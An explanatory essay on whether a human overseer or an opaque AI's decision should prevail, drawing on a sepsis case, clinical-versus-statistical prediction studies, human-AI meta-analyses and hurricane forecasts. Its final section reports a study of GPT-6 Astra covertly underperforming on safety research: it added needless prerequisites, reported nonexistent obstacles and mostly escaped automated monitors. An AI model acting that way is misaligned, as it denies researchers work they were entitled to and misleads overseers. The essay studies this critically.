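# Whom to trust when a human and an opaque AI disagree on a decision the AI was deployed to make

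## What the dilemma is and why automation creates it

Hospitals, banks and public agencies hand some decisions to AI systems because the systems make those decisions better than their staff do. They usually have a person oversee the system as well, because many of these systems are opaque, meaning that users cannot follow or check how the system reached a decision, even when they know its past results. In a disagreement, the human and the AI would act differently on the same decision. The reason for using the AI then conflicts with the reason for overseeing it, and someone has to make the final decision.

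Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (2026) describes one such disagreement in an emergency department in Henderson, Nevada. An ambulance had brought in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure, and the hospital's AI system flagged her for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The hospital's protocol called for rapid intravenous fluids after a sepsis flag, so the charge nurse told Adam Hart, another nurse, to start them. Hart examined the woman and saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. He warned that her kidneys were not keeping up and that a large volume of fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead anyway because of the alert, and Hart refused. A physician who overheard the argument ordered dopamine, which raises blood pressure without adding volume. Euronews' *As AI reshapes patient care, human nurses are pushing back*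 (2025) gives a different ending, in which the woman received a slow infusion of fluids after the physician stepped in.

The charge nurse knew about the alert and the treatment the protocol attached to it, while Hart knew what he had seen at the bedside. What he saw may have been private information, meaning a relevant fact that the human has and the AI was not given, though neither article establishes whether the system had the woman's dialysis history. Hart disputed the treatment that automatically followed the alert, not the alert itself, and the woman may well have had sepsis.

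It is hard to establish whether Hart was right, because nobody knows what the full dose would have done to this woman and the evidence from other patients is mixed. Jorda, Douglas and colleagues (2024), in *Fluid management for sepsis-induced hypotension in patients with advanced chronic kidney disease*, reanalysed a trial that had randomly assigned patients with sepsis and low blood pressure to restricted or liberal fluids. Among the 89 patients on dialysis, 9 of 44 (20.5%) died in the restricted group and 21 of 45 (46.7%) in the liberal group. This favours Hart, but the researchers offer it only as a hypothesis for further work. The comparison also does not cover withholding the first dose, because the kidney patients had already received about 1.8 litres on average before random assignment. In contrast, Yaxley, Lesser and Campbell (2025), in *Care of the chronic dialysis patient in the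 intensive care unit*, cite several retrospective studies that found no relationship between fluid strategy and deaths in dialysis patients with sepsis. *The Physiology, Pathophysiology, and Clinical Implications of Fluid Resuscitation* also reports many studies in which patients with kidney failure had no more complications than others after the standard dose.

### The dilemma as an argument

Set out step by step, the dilemma runs as follows.

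1. The organisation deployed the AI because, on this kind of decision, the AI does better than the human.
2. The organisation kept the human because nobody can verify the AI's decisions. To verify a decision is to establish that it is right by some means other than the system's own word or its average record.
3. When the two disagree, the reason for deploying the AI favours following the AI, and the reason for keeping the human favours following the human.
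4. The human could settle the matter by checking the decision independently, but a human who could do that would not have needed the AI.
5. So in a disagreement, which is the only time the human's judgement can change the decision, the human has two conflicting reasons and no independent way of choosing between them.

An organisation can escape the dilemma by rejecting one of its premises, and sometimes it should. The premise that the AI does better than the staff is empirical and can be false. According to HealthDay's *FDA Approves AI Sepsis Tool That Detects Infection Hours Earlier Than Doctors* (2026), Johns Hopkins University reports that its sepsis system detects cases two to 48 hours earlier than traditional methods and has cut deaths by nearly 20%. Scientific American reports that later evaluations found a different sepsis model, sold by the software company Epic and widely adopted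 by American hospitals, to be substantially less accurate than its marketing claimed. Epic points to studies in which the model improved outcomes and to a newer version that it says performs better. If the AI is worse than the staff, the organisation has bought a bad tool but does not face the dilemma.

The fourth step is the weakest. It rests on the assumption that checking an answer takes the same ability as producing one, which is plainly untrue for some tasks. It also leaves out organisations that bought the AI for speed. A doctor might be able to review any one patient's record as well as the system does, but not every record every few minutes. Such a doctor has the ability to check a disputed decision but may not have the time.

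### Bainbridge's impossible task

The argument is older than machine learning. Bainbridge made it in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which discusses process control, the automatic running of industrial plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge observed that engineers install a control system because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to monitor whether it is doing the job well.

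Bainbridge gave two reasons why this cannot work. The monitor has to know what correct behaviour looks like to notice that something is wrong. In a batch process the variables must follow a particular course over time, so a reading that is correct now is wrong half an hour later, and the operator needs special training or a display of target values to recognise the error. She pointed out that a computer that can generate the target values can also compare them with the readings, and the operator then needs some way of telling whether that computer is working.

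The other obstacle is that no operator can check in real time whether the computer is following its rules, because it works faster than a person, takes more dimensions into account and applies more exactly specified criteria. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. But the engineers automated the decision because they thought human judgement was inadequate for it. In that case, she asked, "which of the decisions is to be accepted?" She concluded that the human monitor has "an impossible task".

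Bainbridge also wrote about the limits of attention (people cannot watch a display for more than about half an hour if little happens on it) and about the loss of skill through disuse. Those problems make the human monitor's position worse, but they are separate from the dilemma, because even a perfectly alert and well-practised operator would not know whose decision to accept.

Her one remedy was for engineers to make the computer decide by methods, and at a pace, that the operator can follow, even where these are not the most efficient. Otherwise an operator who disagrees with the computer cannot trace back through its decisions to find out how far the disagreement extends. Most developers of modern AI have chosen not to do this. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) restates the irony for current systems, in which the people whose imperfections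 the AI is meant to overcome end up overseeing it, and gives medical diagnosis as a typical setting. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) extends it to AI agents, systems that carry out many steps of a task on their own. Agents produce intermediate actions faster than a user can meaningfully review them, and a review of the final output misses many of the errors.

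### When a human can check

How far the dilemma bites depends on what the human can check, and when. Three situations are easy to run together.

**The human can check the answer once it is shown.** *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) uses the example of a maze. Finding out whether any path leads from the entrance to the exit may take an exhaustive search, but if the AI answers yes and draws the path, a person can trace it and see whether it crosses a wall. A valid path settles the disagreement correctly, even if the AI is less accurate than the person on average. A faulty path shows that the AI's answer lacks support, but not that no path exists. And if the question is which of three exits is nearest, a valid path to one of them is not enough, because the person would also need to see the shortest paths to the other two.

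Such tasks are uncommon among those that organisations automate. Fok and Weld tabulated 29 experimental tasks in which people made decisions with an AI's recommendation and an explanation of it. In five, the explanation let people check the answer, and in all five the human and AI together outperformed either alone. The other 24, which included pretrial detention, lending, fraud detection and sepsis treatment, offered no such check. The human and AI together outperformed either alone in only three of these, and in those three they also did so with just the recommendation and a confidence score. Fok and Weld sorted the tasks themselves, after the results were published, so the clean split is weaker evidence than it looks, but it fits the maze example.

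**The human can check the decision later, from its outcome.** A bank that grants a loan eventually learns whether the borrower repays. That is too late to settle the disagreement over that loan, and a single outcome is weak evidence of whom it was right to trust. Fok and Weld imagine two applications that are identical in every recorded respect and get the same advice from the AI. One borrower defaults and the other repays. It would be odd to conclude that trusting the AI was right in one case and wrong in the other, since nothing available at the time distinguished them. Outcomes become informative when there are enough of them to show how often each party is right.

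**The human can never check.** If the bank refuses the loan, nobody finds out whether the applicant would have repaid. If a court detains a defendant before trial, nobody finds out what the defendant would have done if released. When a patient receives one treatment, the result of the alternative stays unknown. In Hart's case, too, laboratory tests might show over the following days whether the woman had an infection, but nothing would show what the fluids would have done. Anyone could see the catheter, which confirmed a fact Hart relied on but not his conclusion.

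The full dilemma arises only when people can't check an answer until later, or can't check it at all. If a person can check an answer on sight, the organisation should have the AI present its answer in a form that makes this possible, and the question of whom to trust largely disappears.

### Opacity and the average record

When two doctors disagree, each can ask the other for reasons. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) discusses a specialist who settles on one treatment and then finds that a neural network recommends another. The specialist cannot question the network or see how it got from the patient's data to its recommendation. This raises the question of how far to revise one's own judgement in response to an output one does not understand, which philosophers call the reconciliation problem.

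Hatherley distinguishes two kinds of opacity in such networks. Training opacity means that experts who inspect the system cannot explain how its settings arose from the training data. Inference opacity means that they cannot explain why a given input produces a given output. Inference opacity matters more in a disagreement, and it makes Bainbridge's problem worse. The computers she described followed rules that somebody had specified, so an engineer with enough time could in principle find the step at which operator and machine diverged. A network with millions of numerical weights may have no such step that a person could recognise.

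Asking the system to explain itself does not fill the gap. *Predicting without explaining, or when algorithmic opacity muddies the waters* (Barot, 2024), an article from the research laboratory of the French data protection authority, describes a model that diagnosed clinical cases from images, sometimes more accurately than physicians, but often misread the images in its stated reasoning. A doctor who checked that reasoning might have rejected a correct diagnosis. Mitchell and colleagues note that agents can also give accounts of their reasoning that do not reflect what drove their actions. A bare number is no easier to assess. Barot points out that the user would usually have to redo the inference behind a risk score of 70 to judge whether it should have been 50.

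The remaining basis for trusting the AI is its track record, and one school of philosophers, the computational reliabilists, thinks a good record is enough. *Beyond transparency* (2025) defines their view as the claim that a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it. Hatherley objects that an algorithm has no single level of reliability, because the level depends on which cases are counted. A system may outperform doctors across the whole population but do worse than them in one town or among patients with one disease, and there may be no obvious reason to prefer one comparison over the others.

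A system's average accuracy can hide poor performance on a particular group. Suppose a system handles 1,000 patients, of whom 50 are on dialysis. It decides correctly for 922 of the 950 others (97%) and for 30 of the 50 on dialysis (60%). Its overall accuracy is 952 out of 1,000, or 95%, which greatly overstates its accuracy for dialysis patients. A separate figure for dialysis patients helps, but it is still an average and doesn't identify which of the 50 the system got wrong. Accuracy records also go out of date, because an updated system may give different answers to the same inputs, and the new answers are not always better.

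The reliabilists are right, though, that a track record can justify relying on a decision without verifying it. Fok and Weld give the case of a human who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. An uncertain human should follow that AI, and doing so is sensible even on the rare occasion when the AI is wrong. But the record only shows who is more likely to be right, not whether this particular decision is correct. The organisation kept a human in place because it did not want to rely on the odds for that.

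### Deciding and advising

The dilemma in its pure form concerns an AI deployed to decide, meaning that its output takes effect unless somebody intervenes. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, summarises an evaluation of a hospital alert that itself activated the rapid response team, the staff who attend patients in sudden decline. With the alert in use, the team was called out more often and fewer inpatients died, though this association does not prove that the alert caused the fall in deaths. When an AI is deployed to advise, by contrast, nothing happens until a person acts, so that person makes the final decision from the start.

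In practice, an adviser with a better record than its user tends to become the decider, partly because of arithmetic. Suppose the AI is right in 90% of cases and the user in 80%, and the user can't tell in any given case which of them is right. If the user follows the AI in a share *q* of cases, the expected accuracy is 0.9*q* + 0.8(1 − *q*), or 0.8 + 0.1*q*. This is highest at *q* = 1, so the best policy is never to override the AI's decision. A conscientious user who reasons this way will approve whatever the AI decides. To have a reason to override it, the user must know something about the particular case. Fok and Weld mention photographers who trust a camera's automatic exposure except in snow, where they know it errs, and Hart's knowledge of the catheter was of the same sort.

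Habit and institutional pressure both encourage people to defer to the machine. *Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem* describes a tendency, long familiar to industrial psychologists, for people who work with a reliable system to become complacent, over-reliant or too doubtful of their own judgment. One form of it is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) reviews the researcher Ben Green's 2022 argument that human oversight of government algorithms works in practice as a rubber stamp. People do not always defer, however. In a 1999 study that Barot cites, marketing forecasters mostly ignored reliable statistical predictions, and when they did adjust the predictions, they did not improve them.

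An organisation's description of its system is therefore a poor guide to which kind it has. The Henderson hospital says that AI "supports, not supersedes" the judgement of its staff, but a protocol had turned the alert into an order, and the nurse who questioned it had to justify himself. Euronews reports that the largest nurses' union in the United States is campaigning to protect nurses from discipline when they disregard automated advice. Nurses would hardly need that protection if they were free to ignore the advice.

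## The arguments for letting the AI's decision stand

The case for following the AI builds on the argument from reliability. If the AI is right more often than the human on this kind of decision, and the human has no good way to identify the cases where the AI is wrong, the human does best to defer every time, which means acting on the AI's decision instead of their own judgement.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) against weighing an authority's decision against one's own reasons, even if one gives it a good deal of weight and goes against it only when those reasons are strong. He was writing about governments and experts, but the argument also applies to an AI. Whenever a person's own reasons outweigh the authority's decision, a less reliable judgement replaces a more reliable one. If the person gives the authority so much weight that this never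 happens, the weighing makes no difference. Weighing helps only if the strength of the person's reasons is a good guide to the authority's mistakes, and the second premise rules that out.

Raz concluded that an authority's decision should replace a person's own reasons rather than be added to them, a view known as pre-emption. It applies only where the person would do better by following the authority than by acting on their own judgment. Linda Zagzebski extended the idea from action to belief in *Epistemic Authority* (2012).

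Pre-emption leaves some room for overrides, because Raz distinguished clear mistakes from large ones. Someone looking at a long addition may notice that the total is a whole number although exactly one of the figures contains a fraction. They then know the total is wrong without adding up the column, even if they are bad at addition. An AI makes a clear mistake in this sense if it prescribes a drug to which the patient has a recorded allergy.

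### A doctor's duty to follow the better judge

Bjerring and Busch (2021), in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, argue that a general practitioner who is unsure how to read an MRI scan should adopt a specialist's opinion, because the specialist knows more and makes fewer mistakes. On the same grounds, they argue, if an AI knows more and makes fewer mistakes than the specialist, the specialist should adopt the AI's opinion. This duty is prima facie, meaning that it holds unless something else overrides it.

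Bjerring and Busch assume an AI that is more accurate and better informed than doctors, and they acknowledge that the systems of their time often were not. They cite a system for referring patients with eye disease that had an error rate of 5.5%, against 6.7% and 6.8% for the two best retina specialists in the study. The gap narrowed considerably when the clinicians could also see the histories and notes they normally use. A doctor who has information the AI lacks may therefore have a weaker duty to defer than a junior colleague who knows less about the patient.

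Other things can excuse a doctor from following a superior system. Some medical know-how may be hard to encode, patients may have a right to refuse AI-assisted care, and the patient's values also matter. Bjerring and Busch imagine a system that ranks removing both breasts as the treatment most likely to succeed, and a patient, Mary, who strongly prefers one of the alternatives. Her doctor can describe the side effects of each treatment but cannot explain why her preferred one ranked so low. They conclude that the duty to defer conflicts with patient-centred medicine, but do not resolve the conflict.

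Grote and Berens (2020) are more guarded. They consider a dermatologist and an algorithm that reach different diagnoses with similar confidence, and think it is hard to say how much weight the algorithm deserves when nobody can see how it reached its answer. Deferring still seems reasonable to them, because the algorithm probably learned from several experts' opinions. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, criticise both papers for favouring deference, though neither recommends it without reservation. Clinicians may take on the duty to defer simply because of how they see the system. *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers* points out that those who regard an AI as the expert will find it hard to justify ignoring its advice.

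### Clinical and statistical prediction

Psychologists tested the first premise long before machine learning. Paul Meehl's *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) reviewed about 20 studies in which clinicians and statistical formulas predicted the same outcomes, and in every one the formula did at least as well as the clinicians. By 1996 there were 136 such studies from many fields, according to a preface by Meehl that Pollock quotes in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. Clinicians' informal judgement was more accurate in no more than 5% of them, and the rest were either ties or wins for the formulas.

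*Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1989) also reports that clinicians who saw the formula's prediction and could depart from it still did no better than the formula alone.

Meehl allowed for exceptions. In his best-known example, a formula gives a 90% probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but the psychologist learns that the professor has just broken a leg. The psychologist should overrule the formula because the injury is beyond dispute, the formula has no term for it, and a broken leg will almost certainly keep the professor at home.

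Most apparent exceptions are less clear-cut. A clinician may feel that a patient is unusually motivated, but that impression may be wrong, and the effect of motivation on the outcome is uncertain. Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions, so their mistaken corrections outnumber the good ones. Clinicians often do not learn how their cases turn out, so they cannot tell which of their exceptions were real.

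A small number of unfounded overrides can cancel the benefit of the good ones. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 900 right. A clinician corrects ten of the 100 errors because of decisive facts the AI lacked, which raises the total to 910. The AI is wrong in 90 of the other 990 cases, or one in eleven. If the clinician also overrides 66 of these on hunches that are no better than chance at finding errors, six of the overrides will correct an error and 60 will introduce one. The total falls to 856, which is 44 fewer than with no overrides. Even 11 such overrides would cancel nine of the ten correct decisions gained.

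Opacity makes real exceptions harder to recognise. Meehl's formulas used a limited set of variables with known weights, so anyone could see what they left out. When a case seems exceptional because of some fact, the user of a neural network often cannot tell whether the network has already allowed for it. If it has, a clinician who adjusts for that fact counts it twice. The dialysis catheter in the Henderson case may have been such a fact.

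### Experiments with people and AI together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. People with AI did better than people without it (Hedges' *g* = 0.64, where *g* is the gap between two average scores in standard deviations). However, the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

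The results depended heavily on which party was stronger. When the human alone was better than the AI alone, the combination outperformed both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI alone was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Since a human made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, the second figure is a fair estimate of how much performance drops, in experiments, when the weaker judge has the final say instead of the AI. Even so, people who used a stronger AI did much better than people working alone (*g* = 0.74).

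One research team used the same interface, participant pool and AI accuracy for several tasks. When the task was to detect fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people using the AI 69%. When the task was to classify pictures of birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time and people using the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. If so, the two premises of the reliability argument tend to be true in the same cases, because the people the AI outperforms are also the ones who cannot pick out its errors.

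Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the 2024 review for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. The 420 papers barely overlap with those in the earlier review. Human-AI combinations again did better than humans alone (*g* = 0.53) and worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.35), although the second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results. The researchers checked just 30 papers by hand at each stage, so some errors in the data are likely. They also found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, which only three experiments in the 2024 review had tried.

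People might work better with an AI than the experiments suggest if they were told whether their answers were right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 review and found that only ten had given any participants this feedback. Where participants got explanations from the AI but no feedback, the human and AI together did clearly worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better (*g* = 0.3), though the interval around that estimate includes zero. None of the studies varied feedback deliberately, so other differences between them may explain the result. Many organisations also can't supply such feedback. A bank, for example, doesn't learn whether the applicants it refused would have repaid their loans.

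There is also better evidence for pooling human and AI judgements than for letting humans overrule the AI. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of written cases in which groups of several doctors and several AI models made the most accurate diagnoses. Doctors often knew the answer when the AI failed, because the two made different kinds of error. The study pooled all their diagnoses, whereas in most of the experiments in the 2024 review one person saw the AI's answer and then decided. A doctor's opinion can therefore improve a pooled decision even if the same doctor would do harm by overriding the AI.

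### Whether doctors will make AI care worse

In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an essay in the medical journal JAMA in August 2026, Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues apply these findings to patient care. They argue that AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at five cognitive tasks, including diagnosis, choosing tests and managing chronic disease. Once AI alone is consistently better, they write, doctors who stay involved to correct its errors are likely to worsen its performance. Emanuel and colleagues forecast that autonomous AI will probably be ready for some medical work by 2030, according to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026).

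*When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics, 2026) describes several of the direct comparisons behind the claim that AI outperforms doctors. OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, against 15.9% for 20 internists who reviewed 302 of them. A Microsoft system reached the right diagnosis about four times as often as doctors on 56 difficult cases, but the doctors had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. In a 2023 randomised trial, patients with type 2 diabetes reached their best insulin dose in a median of 15 days with a voice-based AI, compared with more than 56 days with standard care.

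Emanuel and colleagues concede that most of their evidence comes from simulated consultations, and that in a few recent studies doctors still did as well as the AI or better. But most of the studies did not cover reasoning models, the stronger kind that appeared in late 2024, so they may understate what current systems can do.

None of these comparisons included a doctor who could correct the AI. For its claim that correction does harm, the essay relies on the 2024 meta-analysis, in which at least 20 of the 106 experiments were medical, and on a review of 52 clinical studies. That review, *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), found that AI can improve clinicians' performance but that the two together rarely achieve full complementarity. The essay quotes its finding that teams did not outperform the AI alone. Such teams may still equal the AI, so this finding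 suggests that doctors add nothing, which is a weaker claim than that they do harm.

In a 2024 experiment by Goh and colleagues, reported in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), doctors with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% for doctors without it and 92% for the model alone. Doctors got almost no benefit from access to a model that outscored them. Part of the reason may be inexperience, since *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) notes that many participants in studies of this kind had never used advanced generative AI. Emanuel and colleagues blame algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust and override an algorithm even after learning that it is more accurate. They report that about 75% of studies on the subject find it, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts.

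Two of the essay's four authors have business interests in medical AI. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. This is a good reason to check their selection of studies, but the evidence that human correction does harm comes mainly from other researchers' meta-analyses. The essay has good support for its claim that if an AI is consistently better, a person with the power to overrule it will probably lower its accuracy. But most of the evidence so far on whether AI is consistently better in ordinary care is indirect. John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, did not address either point in his reply. He told Axios that doctors have to be in the loop and doubted that anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them, which concerns what patients want rather than who is more accurate.

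### Hurricane forecasts

Weather forecasting, unlike most of medicine, has a public record of an AI and skilled experts predicting the same real events. In Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry compared Google DeepMind's model with the official forecasts of the US National Hurricane Center. Up to September 6, 2026, the AI predicted where storms would go more accurately than the official forecasts did, by as much as 30% at five days ahead. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that AI models had also beaten the official forecast at nearly every range in 2025. The Center's forecasters interpret and adjust the output of computer models, so the official forecast is already a combination of human and machine. Their storm track forecasts would have been more accurate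 on average if they had issued DeepMind's forecast unchanged.

The AI, however, predicted a storm's strength only about as well as the official forecast did. A method that blends several models and corrects their biases did better than both.

The Center also wants its forecasts to be steady. Computer models can swing back and forth every six or 12 hours, which makes it hard for officials to decide on an evacuation, so the forecasters adjust gradually and knowingly give up some accuracy. For Hurricane Lowell, which brushed Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind had the lowest track error overall, but its early predictions shifted back and forth while the official forecast moved steadily east. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center who compiled the figures, thought the official forecast had settled on the track sooner. An organisation should not defer to an AI because of one measure,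 such as average track error, if it also needs something that the measure leaves out.

### Whether an opaque system can be an authority

People already defer to experts whose reasoning they cannot follow. This is the usual reply to the objection that a decision-maker whose reasoning nobody can follow cannot be an authority, however good its record. Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, points out that a patient would need something like a doctor's training to understand the doctor's reasoning fully, and that people leave their homes ahead of a hurricane because forecasters tell them to. London (2019), whom Bjerring and Busch quote, extends the point to doctors themselves. Often nobody knows why a treatment works, so many ordinary medical decisions are opaque even to the people who make them.

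Bjerring and Busch reply that somebody can usually explain a blood test, even if the doctor who ordered it cannot, whereas nobody may be able to explain a neural network's output. If a drug works for unknown reasons, the doctor can at least tell the patient how large the effect was in trials and who took part in them. A network might rely on a mixture of education, coffee consumption and holidays in Italy that makes sense to no one.

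That difference matters a great deal to a patient who wants an explanation, but it has less bearing on whose decision is more likely to be right, because a baffling combination of features can still predict a disease well. An organisation that uses an opaque system does lose a second way of catching mistakes, since no other specialist can go through the system's reasoning on a particular case. In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) also accept that an algorithm's reliability justifies believing its results, but they do not think this is enough to justify acting on them.

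Ross's comparison also fits patients better than it fits the people who oversee an AI. A doctor overseeing an AI, unlike a patient, can make a diagnosis worth weighing against the AI's. The doctor is more like the general practitioner with the MRI scan, who should defer to the specialist only if the specialist is better. To show that an AI is better than doctors, an organisation has to compare it with doctors who have all the information they would normally use.

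### Averages and disputed cases

Another objection is that an AI's good average accuracy is weak evidence about the cases in dispute. *When the Algorithm Speaks First* takes an extreme version of this view, claiming that accuracy across a test population supports no conclusion about an individual patient. That claim is too strong. If two surgeons have similar caseloads, and one loses 2% of patients in a given operation while the other loses 10%, a patient has good reason to choose the first, even though the patient can't know from either figure how the operation will go.

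When the human and the AI have decided the same cases, the one that was more accurate on average was also right in more of their disagreements, though perhaps only slightly more. When they agree, they are both right or both wrong, so any difference in their accuracy must come from the cases on which they differ.

The objection is stronger when errors cluster. *When the Algorithm Speaks First* contrasts clinicians, whose mistakes are largely particular to each of them, with an algorithm, whose mistakes can affect a whole group of patients at every hospital that uses it. In the earlier example, the AI was right for only 30 of the 50 patients on dialysis. If doctors decide correctly for 40 of those 50, an organisation that always defers to the AI loses ten correct decisions. But anyone can see in advance which patients are on dialysis, so the second premise of the reliability argument does not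 hold for these patients, and the argument supports trusting the doctors for that group and the AI for everyone else. If nobody has identified such a group, a doctor's suspicion that a patient belongs to one is a much weaker reason to override the AI, because clinicians suspect exceptions more often than they find them.

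## The arguments for letting the human's decision stand

People who argue for deferring to the AI point to its record. Much of the case for the human depends on things that record leaves out, such as a fact the AI never received or a purpose that nobody can infer from its scores. People affected by a decision may also be entitled to reasons for it and to someone who is accountable for it, however accurate the AI is.

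### Private information and unfamiliar conditions

The clearest reason to let a human override the AI is that the human knows something relevant that the AI doesn't, as in Meehl's broken leg example. An organisation has to measure how often its overseers have such useful information.

Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, imagine a security service that uses an opaque system to spot threats on camera. The system flags someone who is unarmed. A staff member watches the footage, sees no weapon and takes no action. Nobody could have predicted the mistake, because nobody knew what the system had learned to look for. If the same system controlled a weapon that could choose and attack targets by itself, there might be nobody able to stop it.

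In that example the human can check the answer by looking, so the full dilemma does not arise. Wood and Rebera also make the more ambitious claim that experienced people notice facts a targeting system may miss, through a practical judgement that nobody can reduce to rules. The system may correctly identify an enemy combatant whom the law allows soldiers to attack, but overlook the facts that bear on whether they should. If anyone could reduce this judgement to rules, developers would probably have built them into the system already.

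Michael Santoro, who teaches management at Santa Clara University, takes the opposite view in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point. He imagines soldiers who have a report linking a threat to a white van and little else to go on. To judge whether a white van is harmless or carries explosives, they have to rely on how it moves, when it appears and how close it comes to known threats. Santoro argues that if those cues are regular enough to guide a soldier, engineers can in principle put them into a model, and that otherwise the soldier is relying on intuition under stress and fatigue. He answers the objection from novelty in a similar way, arguing that when a situation is too unfamiliar for a system with extensive operational data, there is little reason to expect that one exhausted person with only seconds to decide would do better.

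Santoro wants commanders to settle in advance how many missed threats they will accept to avoid harming innocent people, instead of leaving that to whoever is on duty. Operators would watch for signs that the whole system was going wrong and would not second-guess individual decisions. He considers this compatible with the US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but not a human in the loop for every decision.

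The essay offers no data, and its argument is narrower than it first appears. Santoro says explicitly that he means an operator with no more information than the system has, so the argument doesn't cover a soldier who recognises the van as the village baker's. He also means an operator under extreme time pressure, unlike Hart, who had time to examine his patient. He grants that oversight can work where errors are visible and people can revisit a decision.

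Santoro is right that unfamiliar conditions make both the human and the AI less reliable, but not necessarily equally. A person can sometimes tell that a situation is strange and hold back, whereas an ordinary classifier returns a label for any input unless its developers gave it a way to abstain. Novelty also weakens the argument for the AI in particular, because the reason to defer to it was its record, and a record from one set of conditions is weak evidence of how it will perform in another. Without that record, neither party has a proven advantage, and the choice depends more on which mistake would be worse.

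Both essays are too hasty about whether a machine could learn the cues. Santoro argues that engineers could in principle model them, but that doesn't help a soldier whose current system lacks them. Wood and Rebera assume that a machine cannot acquire what nobody can write down, but neural networks can learn from examples when people cannot write the rules. Software recognises faces well, for example, although nobody can state how to do it.

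### What a good record leaves open

Suppose two AI systems get the same score in testing. One does what its developers intended, and the other does something else that happened to produce the same answers in the test. If both are opaque, nobody can tell them apart by inspection, and they will give different answers only when conditions change.

"Covert underperformance on safety research tasks", a study OpenAI published on November 4, 2026, documents a case of this in GPT-6 Astra, one of the most capable models then available. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the study at length in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. OpenAI's researchers had noticed that when the model helped them with AI safety research, it added unnecessary prerequisites, abandoned working solutions, and reported obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused itself. One project stalled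 for days, then moved quickly once the team switched to another model.

*OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report from IT之家, describes how the researchers tested the suspicion with pairs of coding tasks. The code in each pair was technically identical. The researchers changed only the variable and function names, the comments and the documentation, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like research on making AI more capable. They scored the work against a marking scheme that the model could not see. Astra completed about 10% of the items in the safety version and about 16% in the capabilities version. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

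Open refusals explained little of this. When the researchers excluded the runs in which Astra refused, the gap fell from six percentage points to five. When they also excluded runs whose chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, included an explicit decision to withhold help, the gap was still 4.7 points. It fell to 0.75 points only when they also excluded every run whose chain of thought contained even a brief ethical doubt. This links the poor work to the doubts but does not prove that the doubts caused it, since tasks that raise doubts may differ in other ways.

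OpenAI's automated misbehaviour monitors did not flag a problem in most of the sessions that first worried the researchers. Often the chain of thought contained no clear decision to do less, so there was nothing obvious to flag. In everyday use by OpenAI's staff, Astra stated in its reasoning a decision to withhold help without telling the user in 0.25% of safety requests and 0.11% of capabilities requests. The experiment suggests that the true rates are higher, because most of the gap there came from runs with no such statement.

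OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was hiding its abilities or obstructing safety research as a strategy. The simplest explanation is excessive caution, since an instruction to be careful widened the gap by half. Some tasks also involved work that a model might reasonably refuse, such as training other models to evade monitors. But an innocent motive does little to help a user decide whether to believe the model. The two versions of each task called for the same skill, so a user could not have predicted the drop from Astra's performance on ordinary coding.

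The study only partly supports deferring to human overseers. People did discover the problem when the monitors had mostly missed it, but they did so by noticing a pattern over many tasks and comparing Astra with another model. When Astra told a researcher that a task was blocked, the researcher could not tell from that report alone whether the obstacle was real. Knowing that an AI sometimes fails covertly is a reason to check it more, but it does not show in which disagreements the AI is wrong.

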